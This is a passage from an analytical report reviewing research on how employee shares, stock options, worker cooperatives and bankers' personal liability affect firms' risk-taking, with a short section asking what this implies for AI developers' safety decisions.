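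Some companies may also use these plans to support their share price. Zhou and colleagues describe how a controlling shareholder can promote a plan and time the sale of some shares to benefit from the good impression it makes on investors. They reject the idea that such motives dominate, but where they are present, a plan might come just before a volatile period without having caused it.

*Employee Stock Ownership Plans and Market Stability* (2025), which covers 10,777 firm-years at Chinese listed companies from 2014 to 2022, reports a different result. It studies crash risk, the tendency of a share to fall suddenly and severely. Measures of crash risk are high for a share that rises a little in most weeks and occasionally collapses, and low for an equally volatile share that slips a little in most weeks and occasionally jumps.

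The study compares each company with itself at other times and measures crash risk in the year after the company reports a plan. Plans were associated with lower crash risk on both measures, by a little more than a quarter of a standard deviation. Matching companies in three ways gave similar results. The reduction was greater where more employees took part and where investors paid closer attention.

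Share prices can crash when managers have hidden bad news for a long time and it all comes out at once. Employees often know the bad news already, and those with shares have a reason to want problems dealt with early. The finding is therefore more relevant to safety than most results about volatility, although the news is mainly commercial and the evidence that plans bring it out sooner is indirect. However, employees with shares to sell might prefer to keep bad news quiet for a while. According to the same study, some other researchers have found no reduction in crash risk, or even an increase, when executives hold most of the plan or the company discloses little about it.

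The two Chinese findings can both be true. A company may have more variable profits because it starts several uncertain research projects, and fewer sudden collapses because it admits its failures promptly. Someone who looked only at volatility would think it riskier than a company that hides its mistakes for years.

### A natural experiment with executives' options

All of these studies have the weakness that companies chose what to give their staff. Shue and Townsend (2013), in *Swinging for the Fences*, avoided this problem for executives by using a quirk in how American companies award options. Many companies award them in cycles, usually of two years, and give an executive either the same number of options or options of the same total value in each year of the cycle. Using pay data from 1983 to 2010, Shue and Townsend detected such cycles in more than 40% of the cases where an executive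 received options in a given year.

Under a fixed-value plan, the value of the grant stays flat during a cycle and tends to jump when a new one begins. The date of the jump could still reflect a negotiation, for instance if an executive planning a bold strategy asks for an early increase. Shue and Townsend therefore predicted the date from the executive's past cycles. If earlier cycles had begun in 1990 and 1992, they predicted the next would begin in 1994, even if it actually began in another year. They then checked whether risk rose in the predicted years.

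Shue and Townsend also compared fixed-number and fixed-value plans when the whole stock market moved. Suppose two executives each receive 10,000 options worth $20 apiece, and a rising market then lifts both companies' share prices by 20%. A new option is now worth about $24, so the executive on a fixed-number plan gets $240,000 of options, while the one on a fixed-value plan still gets $200,000, or about 8,300 options. Neither executive caused the difference. The comparison assumes that the two kinds of company would otherwise have responded to the market in the same way. Shue and Townsend found support for this in companies that had used such plans at other times but were not using them when the market moved.

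Shue and Townsend found that a 10% increase in the value of new options raised share-price volatility by 2% to 6%. Volatility of 40%, for example, would rise to between 40.8% and 42.4%. The effect was larger in finance and high technology, and when the new grant was large relative to the options an executive already held. They regard their figures as a lower bound because they measured changes over a single year, while options usually vest over several.

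Most of the extra volatility came from borrowing. If a company has $100 million of assets and no debt, shareholders lose 10% when the value of its assets falls by 10%. If it owes $50 million, they lose 20%. Borrowing makes a company riskier without changing anything it makes or does, and an executive can decide to borrow, but a programmer or a laboratory technician can't. The experiment is therefore good evidence that options can change behaviour, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a company gave options to its whole staff.

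Billings found that the effect of chief executives' options on research spending fades as the options accumulate. The study covers 18,329 observations of large American companies between 1993 and 2009. Billings estimated how much each chief executive's options would change in value if the share price became more volatile. For the median chief executive, a 1% increase in volatility would add about $49,000. Research spending rose with this gain up to about the 60th percentile, then levelled off, and declined slightly among the chief executives with most to gain from volatility.

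Patents and profits from research followed a similar curve. The flattening was generally concentrated among chief executives with more wealth tied up in the company, which fits the theory that people become protective of a large paper fortune. The pattern is not conclusive, because the curve for research spending kept its shape but was no longer statistically significant when Billings compared each chief executive only with the same person in other years. Billings also had no equivalent of Shue and Townsend's chance variation in grants. The two findings are compatible, since extra options may encourage risk-taking in someone who has few but have little effect on someone who already has many.

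Research on executives also includes a rare case in which a company's risk arose from a danger to people. In *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk* (2013), Todd Gormley and colleagues studied companies that faced possible lawsuits after scientists discovered that chemicals they were using cause cancer. Chief executives whose pay was less option-like did more to reduce their company's risk. They tended to cut debt and research spending, hold more cash, and buy businesses in other industries. These steps would help a company survive lawsuits but would not reduce anyone's exposure to the chemicals.

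### Who chooses equity pay

Selection can reverse the apparent sign of an effect as well as exaggerate it, as Shue and Townsend found when they studied dividends. Paying a dividend lowers the share price, and most executives' options are not adjusted for this, so options should discourage dividends. A simple comparison across companies showed a strong relationship in the opposite direction. When Shue and Townsend used only the chance variation in grants, they found that options led to slower dividend growth.

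For ordinary staff, one of the clearest selection effects is that risky companies grant more options, as Oliver Spalt documented in *Probability Weighting and Employee Stock Options* (2013). This is puzzling because cautious employees should place a low value on options in a volatile company. Spalt's explanation is that people tend to give too much weight to small chances of a large gain, as buyers of lottery tickets do. A risky company can then pay staff partly in options that they value highly. If so, companies grant more options because they are risky, rather than taking more risk because their staff hold options.

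The link between options and innovation has the same problem. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Options NOT ownership equal innovation* (2016), an article about the research by Chang and colleagues, says that offering options widely "will definitely help" companies. But Khan (2023), in *Essays in Corporate Finance and Corporate Innovation*, found that companies grant more options to ordinary staff when they already have more patents, citations to those patents and breakthrough inventions. Such companies have good reason to stop rivals from hiring away employees with valuable knowledge. Chang and colleagues' more detailed results, such as the weaker link where staff own more shares, are harder to explain this way, but they don't rule out this explanation.

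Options also affect who joins and who stays. Oyer and Schaefer thought this was a better reason for granting them widely than motivating employees to work harder. A grant attracts people who are optimistic about the company, since they value the options more than others would. Options help retain employees partly because share prices in an industry tend to rise together. When rivals are doing well and offering higher pay, an employee's existing options have usually gained value too, so leaving costs more. A company full of optimists might take more risks even if the options didn't change anyone's behaviour after joining.

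*Do Employee Share Owners Face Too Much Financial Risk?* found a tolerance for risk among people who hold their employer's shares, so these people may also be unusual. If risk-tolerant people are more likely to become staff shareholders, their companies should look riskier than others, but Bova and colleagues found them to be safer. The shareholders' temperament is therefore unlikely to explain that finding, though it could still be that steady companies attract staff shareholders.

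### Loans and board seats without shares

Most employee owners share in both their company's gains and its losses, and sometimes they also have a vote. Researchers can study some of these features separately in Japanese and German companies.

Many Japanese employees have lent savings to their employer through company deposit programmes. A depositor earns interest and gets the money back if the company survives, but gains nothing extra if it triples in value. This payoff is roughly the opposite of a stock option's, so depositors have good reason to prefer a company that takes few risks and stays solvent.

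Dasgupta, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Employee Inside Debt and Firm Risk-Taking*, studied 2,104 Japanese firms. Firms with more deposits from their employees had less volatile shares and made fewer risky investments, but they also had more debt relative to their size. To better judge whether the deposits caused these differences, they used a 2003 law that changed where the deposits ranked among a bankrupt company's debts. Employees responded by withdrawing large sums, so deposits fell for a reason that no single company had chosen. However, employees may have withdrawn more from companies they already thought were in trouble, so the comparison may not fully isolate the effect of the deposits.

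Germany gives workers board seats without requiring them to own shares. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) describes a system in which workers elect representatives to companies' supervisory boards, and separate works councils take part in daily decisions at each workplace. Companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany must give workers half of the board seats, though the chair, whom shareholders can choose, breaks ties. Workers have a third of the seats in many smaller companies.

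German companies with worker directors built up more capital than similar companies without them, according to *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021) by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, whereas Faleye and colleagues' results might suggest that control by workers reduces investment. The study compared stock corporations founded shortly before and shortly after a reform in August 1994, which removed the requirement to give workers a third of board seats for new companies but kept it for older ones. It found no clear difference in profitability or debt. Equitable Growth's summary for American readers, also titled *Labor in the Boardroom*, reports that wages did not change significantly and that companies with worker directors outsourced less.

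Chen Lin, Thomas Schmid and Yuhai Xuan studied the larger companies in *Employee Representation and Financial Leverage* (2018), using the 2,000-employee threshold and the introduction of the half-the-seats rule in 1976. They found that stronger worker representation led companies to borrow more. They argue that workers and banks have similar interests because both receive fixed payments and lose if the company fails. Banks that expect worker directors to oppose reckless plans can offer better terms.

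This may also explain why the Japanese companies had more debt but less risk. Debt makes a company riskier if nothing else changes, and the executives Shue and Townsend studied increased volatility mainly by taking on more of it. But a company with a steady business can safely carry more debt. Researchers who measure risk-taking by debt alone could therefore mistake a cautious company for a risky one.

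### Shares, options and votes

The table groups the main findings by what people held and whether they had a say. "Panel comparison" means the researchers relied mostly on controls, matching or similar methods, and had no clear outside event that changed what people held.

| Study | What they held | Formal say in decisions | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bova and colleagues | Staff shares | Usually little | Panel comparison | Lower firm risk |
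| Lepetit and colleagues | Staff and executive shares in banks | Varies | Panel comparison | Lower bank risk |
| Faleye and colleagues | Staff shares | Voting block | Panel comparison | Fewer risks, less investment, slower growth |
| Chang and colleagues | Staff options | None from the options | Panel comparison | More innovation |
| Zhou and colleagues | Staff shares in China | Some, through the plan | Panel comparison | More variable profits, more research |
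| *Employee Stock Ownership Plans and Market Stability* | Staff shares in China | Some, through the plan | Panel comparison | Lower crash risk |
| Shue and Townsend | Executive options | Executives run the firm | Near-random grants | Higher volatility, mostly from debt |
| Billings | Chief executives' options | Executives run the firm | Panel comparison | Research rises, then levels off |
| Dasgupta and colleagues | Staff loans in Japan | None from the loans | Change in law | Lower firm risk, more debt |
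| Jäger, Schoefer and Heining | No stake required | A third of board seats | Change in law | More capital, no clear change in debt |
| Lin, Schmid and Xuan | No stake required | Half of board seats | Legal threshold | More debt, on better terms |

The type of asset people hold explains the disagreement better than whether they can vote. Shares are associated with lower risk even where staff have little formal say, and so are loans, which carry no vote. Options are associated with bolder behaviour, both among executives who run the company and among staff who don't. Chang and colleagues' finding that staff shares weaken the link between options and innovation also fits this explanation.

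Votes probably matter too, but the evidence on them is more limited. The German results show that a formal role for workers need not reduce investment. They don't show what workers would do with full control, because workers with a third of the seats can be outvoted, and even with half, they can lose to the chair's casting vote. Faleye and colleagues came closer to studying workers with real power, but the companies in their study may have given staff large blocks of shares because they were already in difficulty.

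China is the main exception. Its plans give staff shares and some say in the company, but Zhou and colleagues still found more variable profits. Part of this may come from the cash that plans can raise, the discounts on the shares or the motives of controlling shareholders. The estimates are also unstable, so the true effect could be much smaller than 2.4.

The evidence is also stronger for options than for shares. Shue and Townsend come close to showing that options cause executives to take more risk, but the evidence linking staff shares to caution still comes from comparing companies that chose for themselves how to pay staff. It is more likely than not that shares make ordinary staff somewhat more cautious about risks to their company, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

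## How worker cooperatives compare with conventional firms

Employees of listed companies rarely have enough votes to decide anything, so their record is weak evidence of how workers would run a firm they controlled. Worker cooperatives are a better test because their members elect the board. In theory, members should be cautious because their jobs and some of their savings are in the same firm, and reluctant to invest if they lose their claim on the firm when they leave. Economists have compared cooperatives with similar conventional firms in the United States, Italy, France and Uruguay. The cooperatives keep employment steadier and don't seem to fail more often, but there is little evidence that they choose safer businesses. Whether they invest enough seems to depend largely on the rules they operate under.

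### Who bears a shock

Some of the most careful comparisons come from the plywood industry in Washington State. *The Behavior of Worker Cooperatives* (Craig and Pencavel, 1992) covers 41 mills from 1968 to 1986: 11 cooperatives, 21 conventional mills with a union and nine without one. All used much the same process, and none was large enough to influence the price of plywood. In the cooperatives each member had one vote, and nearly everyone earned the same hourly wage.

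Plywood was a risky business. According to price data in Craig and Pencavel's *Participation and Productivity* (1995), the inflation-adjusted price of logs rose fivefold between 1970 and 1979, then fell by more than three-quarters in three years. Seven of the state's 13 plywood mills were cooperatives in 1990, although Meade had thought that cooperatives could thrive only where demand did not fluctuate too much. To join one, a worker had to buy a share, which could take most or all of their wealth. In the 1980s, shares in the most profitable mills were offered for more than $80,000. As in the theory, these workers were badly diversified, but they had chosen to be, even though the industry was volatile.

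The cooperatives responded differently from other mills when prices changed. The table shows Craig and Pencavel's estimates of the effects of a 10% rise in the price of plywood. A fall in the price would have the opposite effects.

| Type of mill | Hourly pay | Hours per worker | Jobs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | +9.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +9.1% |
| Conventional, with a union | +1.9% | +3.7% | +7.0% | +18.2% |
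| Conventional, no union | −0.2% | +7.3% | +6.1% | +15.1% |

When plywood prices fell, cooperative members took a pay cut and kept their jobs, while the unionised mills mostly protected hourly pay and cut jobs and hours. This difference is clear, but the estimates for mills without a union are imprecise because there were few of them.

*Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms* (Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi, 2006) found a weaker version of this pattern across the Italian economy, using company accounts and social security records from 1982 to 1994. When a firm's sales were 10% above their usual trend, pay rose by about 1% in cooperatives and by 0.3% to 0.5% in conventional firms. Employment rose by about 2.7% in cooperatives and 3.8% in conventional firms, while the stock of buildings and equipment rose by about 2% in both.

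Workers who moved between cooperatives and conventional firms earned about 14% less in the cooperative, even counting any dividends. They may have accepted lower pay in return for a steadier job or a say in running the firm. However, Italian cooperatives at that time could also legally pay less than the minimum rates that unions had negotiated for their industry. The steadier jobs were mainly for members. Most workers were members, but non-members were more likely to be out of work after a bad year.

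Steady employment in a cooperative is better understood as a way of sharing risk than as a sign of caution. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each earn $50,000, and a fall in sales leaves it with $500,000 less to pay them. A conventional firm might dismiss ten people, who would each lose $50,000, while a cooperative might cut everyone's pay by $5,000. Workers lose $500,000 in total either way, and the firm took the same risk. Spreading the loss could even make members more willing to take risks, because no one has to fear losing a whole salary if a project fails.

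Risk-sharing can also mislead researchers who measure risk by how much a firm's profits vary. If pay falls whenever the firm's income falls, profits after pay will look steady because workers are absorbing the shocks, even though the business is just as risky.

Recent Italian evidence shows that workers who buy their employer take on this risk, in effect swapping some of their fixed pay for pay that depends on results. *Buying Out the Means of Production* (Benveniste, 2026) uses records from 1980 to 2021 to compare firms that became cooperatives through a buyout with similar firms that restructured in the same year under conventional ownership. Base weekly pay fell by about 9% relative to the comparison firms. Including members' share of the profits, their total pay was 2.4% higher, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

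Employment fell by 36% in the year after a worker buyout, relative to the comparison firms, and took about two years to recover. Benveniste thinks that most of the workers who left chose to, partly because members had to put their unemployment benefits into the new firm. If so, those who stayed were probably more willing than average to take a financial risk, which makes it harder to infer from cooperatives how a typical workforce would behave if it took control.

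### Survival

Craig and Pencavel found no material difference in failure rates between cooperative and conventional plywood mills, and the cooperatives kept between 40% and 50% of the region's production from 1968 to 1986. If worker control led to reckless or incompetent decisions, cooperatives should fail more often than other firms.

In *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?*, Burdín (2013) used monthly social security records for 29,125 Uruguayan firms founded between 1997 and 2009, of which workers controlled 223. By the end of the period, 53% of the conventional firms had closed, compared with 40% of the worker-controlled ones. These figures aren't directly comparable, because most of the conventional firms had fewer than six workers, and very small firms close more often. Burdín therefore left out firms that started with fewer than six workers and adjusted for size, pay,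 industry, founding date and taxes. The worker-controlled firms were still 29% less likely to close in any given month than similar conventional firms.

Burdín found that cooperatives were less likely to close than conventional firms both in Uruguay's severe economic crisis of 1999 to 2002 and in the boom of 2004 to 2007, and if anything the difference was slightly larger in the boom. If members were simply keeping weak firms open to save their jobs, the difference should have been larger in the crisis, when other work was scarce. Steadier employment accounted for about a third of the difference in closures. Flexible pay did not explain it, since firms whose pay varied more were more likely to close.

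The advantage came from services, where firms need relatively little equipment. Burdín found no clear difference in manufacturing or transport. The records don't show why a firm closed, so a successful firm that a rival bought and absorbed could count as a failure, though Burdín thinks this was rare. Cooperatives may also start up in industries where their prospects are good, or attract unusually committed workers, and either could explain some of the advantage. The study is good evidence that worker control need not endanger a firm, but weaker evidence that it makes a firm safer.

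American research has produced similar findings for companies in which employees own shares but usually have little control. Burdín describes a 2004 study by Park, Kruse and Sesil, who found that listed companies were more likely to survive if employees owned at least 5% of the stock, and suggested that steadier employment might be the reason. In a 2017 book, Fidan Ana Kurtulus and Douglas Kruse examined the two American recessions between 1999 and 2011, using data on 8,000 listed companies (NCEO, *New Research on Job Stability and Employee Ownership*, 2017). They linked employee ownership to both steadier employment and higher survival, according to the publisher's summary, *How Did Employee Ownership Firms Weather the Last Two Recessions?* (Upjohn Institute).

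These results are consistent with Bova and colleagues' finding that volatility is lower where staff own shares, but here too the firms may have had sound finances before they adopted the share plan.

### Investment and the horizon problem

In theory, the horizon problem leads firms to invest too little if members lose their claim when they leave, but not if members can sell their shares. Members of the plywood cooperatives could sell their shares to a newcomer, subject to the board's approval, and Craig and Pencavel found no meaningful difference in age between the cooperatives' machines and those of conventional mills. This fits the theory, although shares tended to sell for much less than membership was worth, so members who sold did not recover the full value of what they had helped to build.

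French cooperatives are a harder test, because departing members generally get back only what they paid for their shares. *Productivity, Capital and Labor in Labor-Managed and Conventional Firms* (Fakhfakh, Pérotin and Gago, 2011) covers about 7,000 firms a year with at least 20 employees, including about 500 cooperatives. One sample spans seven industries from 1987 to 1990, and the other four manufacturing industries from 1989 to 1996. In every industry, the cooperatives' fixed assets grew at least as fast as those of conventional firms. In most industries, cooperatives also had about as much capital per worker, and in the rest, conventional firms had more.

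Fakhfakh and colleagues also tested whether the cooperatives were too small to be efficient, as they would be after years of investing too little. A firm is too small in this sense if doubling its workforce and equipment would more than double its output. In the later sample, which included a recession, this was true of cooperatives in two of the four industries. But the pattern largely disappeared when the researchers assumed that both kinds of firm used the same technology, which isolates differences in how much labour and capital they had. Overall, the cooperatives were at least as productive as conventional firms.

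French law requires a cooperative to put part of its profit into a collective reserve that members can never divide among themselves, so these results don't show that members would invest enough if the choice were entirely theirs. If the firm closes, whatever remains goes to another cooperative or a charity. In 2006, these reserves averaged about €28,300 per employee, while the average member's own stake was €6,300.

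A locked reserve has two opposite effects on the horizon problem. It gives members more reason to underinvest, because they can't take any of the reserve with them when they leave, but it also limits how much they can underinvest. Under the Italian rules that Pencavel and colleagues describe, a cooperative with €100,000 of net revenue had to keep at least €20,000, even if every member was about to retire. The minimum is now 30%, according to Benveniste, and cooperatives pay no tax on profits they put into the reserve. Some researchers even worry that French cooperatives accumulate too much collective capital.

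French firms also keep money in the business by holding employees' profit-related pay in blocked accounts. The firm can use this money for a time, but it still belongs to the employee. In 2005, employees received an average of about €3,700 each in profit-related pay, and most of it stayed in these accounts. The arrangement resembles the remedy that Vanek's side of the debate proposed for the horizon problem.

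The evidence from elsewhere is less favourable. Burdín reports that Uruguayan worker-controlled firms in a 2009 survey had less capital and lower investment rates than conventional ones. Members own individual shares in fewer than 10% of these firms, so the horizon problem could be the cause. Benveniste estimates that assets per worker fell by 21% in the Italian buyouts. The estimate isn't statistically significant, but it is too imprecise to rule out a substantial fall. Pencavel and colleagues found that very low and very high levels of capital per worker were both more common among the older Italian cooperatives than among conventional firms.

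Cooperatives may also invest little because lenders are cautious. The plywood cooperatives could easily borrow for a few months but struggled to get long-term loans. Banks usually wanted a mortgage on the mill's plant or equipment, or a limit on what members could pay themselves. The most common outside lender was a federal agency, the Small Business Administration, which required proof that the mill could not raise the money privately. Banks had some reason to worry, since members who control a firm can pay themselves the borrowed money or, as Burdín notes, gamble with it.

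On balance, cooperatives do not inevitably neglect long-term investment, and well-designed rules seem able to limit the horizon problem. But all of these studies measure spending on assets such as buildings and machines, which outsiders can see and lenders can often seize. They do not show whether members would pay for a safety test whose benefit might come years later or never be visible.

### Fagor

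The best-known failure of a large cooperative shows that workers with a lot to lose can still take on too much risk. Fagor Electrodomésticos made household appliances in Spain's Basque Country. It began in 1956 as Ulgor, the first industrial cooperative of what became Mondragon, a group of cooperatives with about 80,000 workers. Fagor's members elected the council that appointed its managers. The cooperative added a share of its profits to each member's individual capital account, and paid out the account when the member left or retired.

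On paper, this arrangement addressed both main worries about cooperatives. The accounts gave members a reason to care about the firm's long-term value, and they would lose their savings as well as their jobs if it failed. Fagor nevertheless borrowed heavily to expand abroad, and in 2005 it bought Brandt, a large French appliance maker. Then the Spanish property market collapsed, and demand for new kitchens fell sharply. Fagor's sales fell by about a third between 2007 and 2012, while cheaper Asian producers put pressure on its prices.

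Fagor responded much as the plywood mills had. Members accepted pay cuts, and other Mondragon cooperatives lent it money. These measures spread the losses more widely but did not restore demand or repay the debt, and they may have delayed harder decisions. By the autumn of 2013 Fagor owed more than €800 million. Mondragon refused to put in more money, and Fagor filed for bankruptcy.

The members lost the money in their capital accounts, although most of them found work in other Mondragon cooperatives or took early retirement. People without a vote had less protection. Only about a third of Fagor's roughly 5,600 workers were members, and employees of its foreign subsidiaries had no claim to a job elsewhere in the group. Small savers who had bought Fagor's bonds also lost money.

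There is little need to explain Fagor's debt by the borrowing mistake that Pejovich described, in which current members enjoy the gains and their successors repay the loan. Many conventional companies also borrowed to expand before 2008 and then failed, and Fagor's members bore the consequences themselves. Fagor's failure shows that worker control and a concentrated stake are not enough to prevent a firm from over-reaching. A single failure doesn't show that cooperatives over-reach more often than other firms, and the Uruguayan evidence suggests that they don't.

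### Why cooperatives are a weak guide to AI developers

AI developers are larger than most of these firms and need far more capital. France's roughly 1,900 worker cooperatives had an average of about 21 workers each in 2008, and only about one in 2,000 had more than 2,000 employees. Anthropic had about 5,300 when it listed. A French member's €6,300 might help buy a van or a lathe, but training a frontier model can cost billions of dollars, which a developer has to raise largely from outside investors. Those investors will usually want some control in return, but in an Italian worker cooperative they can hold no more than a third of the votes.

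Cooperative members also have less to gain from a single bold release than employees with shares in a listed company. At the listing price, Anthropic's staff held equity worth an average of about $47 million each, although the actual holdings are surely very unequal. Employees with listed shares can sell them soon after a success, whereas cooperative members usually benefit only through higher pay over many years.

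Members of a successful cooperative sometimes sell it for a large payout. Olympia Veneer, founded in 1921 as the first of the plywood cooperatives, became very profitable. It bought back the shares of departing members, and by the time its owners sold it to the United States Plywood Corporation in 1954, only a few of its workers still owned shares. French law makes such a sale very difficult, so members of a thriving cooperative there don't face the same temptation.

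Equal votes matter too. In the plywood mills, members had similar pay and stakes, so they had similar reasons to accept or refuse a risk. Staff at an AI developer may disagree much more because their holdings differ widely in size and kind. One vote each would leave the choice to the typical employee, while votes in proportion to shares would leave it to those with the most shares. Cooperatives also tend to narrow differences in pay. In the Italian buyouts, pay near the top of the scale fell by almost 13% relative to the comparison firms. A similar fall would be hard to sustain in an industry whose companies compete fiercely for a few researchers.

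None of these studies measured harm to people outside the firm. The plywood cooperatives had more injuries than conventional mills, so even members' own safety did not always get priority. The locked reserve is probably the part of this record most likely to be useful to AI developers, because it doesn't rely on owners wanting to spend money on the future. A developer could similarly bind itself to spend a fixed share of its revenue on safety, though someone would still have to check that the money bought real precautions.

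## Banks owned by the people who ran them

Banking history comes closer than cooperatives to testing how owners behave when outsiders would bear much of the harm. Banks work mostly with borrowed money. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans, funded by $5 from its owners and $95 from depositors and other lenders. If the loans lose $8 of their value, the owners lose $5 and somebody else loses $3, perhaps a depositor, another bank or, after a rescue, the taxpayer. The failure of a large bank can also hurt people who never dealt with it, because other firms find it harder to borrow.

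Bankers have often owned much of the bank they ran, and the law has sometimes made them liable for more than they invested. Banks seem to have taken fewer risks when creditors could also take a banker's house and savings. Even very large shareholdings did not always keep bankers careful when their shares were all they could lose, as the failures of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers showed in 2008.

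### Marriage and liability in New England

Shareholders in nineteenth-century American national banks had double liability. If the bank failed, they lost their investment, and creditors could also demand up to the face value of their shares. Traditionally, much of a wife's property passed to her husband at marriage, so his creditors could take that too. New England states then passed laws protecting wives' property, so bankers who married afterwards had less to lose.

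*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) used these laws to compare banks between 1867 and 1880. Two bankers might each have $10,000 and each marry a woman with $20,000, one before the law and the other after it. The first would have $30,000 that creditors might take and the second only $10,000, even if they owned the same number of shares.

Banks whose managers married after a law that reduced their liability had more debt relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were greatest for the bankers whose liability fell most.

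This is some of the best evidence on how owners' exposure affects risk, because legislators rather than banks decided when the law changed. Bankers who married later may have been younger, and inexperience could explain some of the reckless lending. But it would not easily explain why the effects were larger when liability fell further. Fraud and hidden losses are also closer to external harm than share-price volatility is. The fall in deposits is more ambiguous, since some depositors may have withdrawn their money in time.

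Research on other periods has found similar results. Diao, Golubov and Pandes (2026), in *Limited Liability in Investment Banking and Firms' Access to Capital*, cite studies by Benjamin Esty and Richard Grossman, who found that American banks under stricter liability rules took less risk in the early twentieth century. Managers with more to lose may also close a failing bank sooner. Anderson, Calomiris and Rhee (2026), in *Choosing To Fail*, link substantial personal liability to early, orderly closures, although the effect was weaker for national banks, which had double liability. A drawback of substantial personal liability was that credit shrank more in downturns.

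Liability seems to affect pollution too. Diao and colleagues cite two studies of this. Pat Akey and Ian Appel found in 2021 that companies' subsidiaries emitted more toxic chemicals when the law gave stronger protection from cleanup costs. Bucourt found in 2024 that companies' environmental performance improved after Ontario extended liability for contamination to executives and directors.

### How investment-bank partnerships worked

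Investment banks help companies issue shares and bonds, and many also trade securities themselves. For much of the twentieth century, American investment banks were partnerships. Krause writes in *Investment bank partnerships* that an employee promoted to partner put money into the bank in return for part of its equity, and the bank repaid that money when the partner left. The partners who managed the bank had unlimited liability, so if it couldn't pay its debts, creditors could pursue everything they owned.

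Suppose 50 partners each have $2 million invested in the bank and $3 million elsewhere, and the bank loses $150 million. The bank's capital covers the first $100 million and the partners pay the remaining $50 million from their other wealth, so each partner loses $3 million in total. If the bank were a company with limited liability, each would lose $2 million and its creditors would lose $50 million.

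Partners with unlimited liability can still lose only what they own. If the same bank lost $400 million, the partners could pay only $250 million between them, and Shavell's model implies that they would have no financial reason to care about losses beyond that.

Partners had unlimited liability, so they could lose their homes over a colleague's bad trade. This gave them a strong reason to watch one another, and they were able to because they ran the bank together and chose who could join them. An employee with shares in a large company has much less reason to check a colleague's decisions, and often has no authority to question them.

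Partners also had reason to think about the bank's long-term future, because they couldn't sell their stakes on a market and normally left their capital in the bank until they retired. Morrison and Wilhelm (2008), in *The Demise of Investment Banking Partnerships*, argue that partnerships helped develop bankers' skills. A partner who hoped to retire with his capital needed capable successors to put in new money and keep the clients, so it made sense to train them.

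But partners could sometimes withdraw their capital. Diao and colleagues report that several partners at Goldman Sachs did so after the bank lost heavily on bond trading in 1994. Unlimited liability gives partners a reason to avoid trouble, but also to leave once the bank is in trouble, which takes money out of the bank when it most needs it.

### From partnership to listed company

The New York Stock Exchange barred listed companies from membership until 1970. Investment banks then went public in waves, and Goldman Sachs was the last of the largest, in 1999. Morrison and Wilhelm argue that new technology had made bankers' personal skills less important, which weakened the case for a partnership. Trading also needed more capital than partners could easily supply. Listing brought in money from outside shareholders and made bankers' own stakes easier to sell. Personal liability usually ended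 at the same time, if it hadn't already.

Diao and colleagues studied underwriting at six banks that gave up unlimited liability, including Bear Stearns, Salomon Brothers and Goldman Sachs. In underwriting, a bank buys a company's new shares or bonds at a fixed price and resells them to investors. If investors won't pay that price, the bank bears the loss. The researchers compared each bank's deals in the four years before and after the change with those of similarly ranked banks that kept the same legal form.

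After the change, the six banks' clients were younger, more often technology companies, and had more volatile shares. The average credit rating of the companies whose bonds they underwrote fell by about one notch. Diao and colleagues found no such pattern at other banks that went public without a change in liability, which suggests that the loss of personal liability mattered more than the listing.

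The banks do not seem to have become careless. They spent no less time preparing each offering, and their clients' shares were no more likely to do badly in the long run. Helping a young technology company raise money does not necessarily harm anyone. Diao and colleagues warn that restoring personal liability could make it harder for such companies to find investors.

Six banks is a small sample, and they chose when to adopt limited liability. A bank that expected riskier clients might have adopted it in order to serve them, and Diao and colleagues do not claim to show causation. Bear Stearns and Lehman collapsed in 2008 because of mortgage securities, as Tuft and Yimfor point out in *Financial Intermediary Relationships and Public Market Access* (2026), and underwriting did not ruin banks that year.

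### Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers

When Bear Stearns was about to go public in 1985, an analyst told *The New York Times* that partnerships are "managed more prudently than public companies" because partners risk their own money. Bear Stearns employees still owned about 30% of the bank's stock in 2007, according to NCEO's *Bear Stearns and Employee Ownership*. The bank's ESOP owned a little under 3%, and individual employees owned an estimated 27%, mostly through award plans for "key" staff.

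Staff also owned about 30% of Lehman Brothers, according to a 2008 pay briefing by the bank. That figure includes stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later. Both banks' figures include top executives' holdings, so ordinary staff owned less than 30%.

Lehman had granted shares widely since it went public in 1994, partly to create a community of "risk managers" with a stake in the firm. But under the scale for 2008, an assistant earning $60,000 would receive $600 of stock a year, while a banker earning $2.5 million would receive $1.5 million. Staff had to wait five years to sell their shares, though Lehman shortened this to three for new awards in 2008. Bear Stearns' *Form 10-K/A* describes a similar five-year restriction on its executives' stock units.

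Both banks took ruinous risks despite these large stakes and long waiting periods. *Paid to Fail* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2010) reports that both invested aggressively and substantially increased their borrowing. In March 2008 Bear Stearns ran short of cash, and JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it with about $29 billion in lending from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. JPMorgan paid about $10 a share for stock that had closed at $99.70 the previous November. Lehman filed for bankruptcy that September, and the panic that followed did enormous damage to people who had never owned its shares.

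On July 1, 2008, Lehman granted its staff, except the most senior executives, another $340 million of stock. Its share price had fallen by about two-thirds since February. The bank wanted to keep its employees and signal confidence in its future, but it went bankrupt 11 weeks after the grant.

Lehman also protected some bankers' pay from poor results. In 2007, profits before pay fell by $3.4 billion in its fixed-income division, whose business included mortgage securities. Under the bank's formula, the division's pay would have fallen by $888 million, but the briefing lists a discretionary adjustment that restored $808 million. Bankers in the division could still lose money on their shares.

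### Incentives or mistaken beliefs

The top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman made large net gains between 2000 and 2008, even though their banks collapsed. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) showed in *The Wages of Failure* that the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales over that period, and those at Lehman about $1 billion. These sums exceeded the value of the shares they had held at the start of the period. Many commentators had wrongly assumed that the executives lost their fortunes along with their banks, and concluded from this that their pay could not have encouraged them to take such risks.

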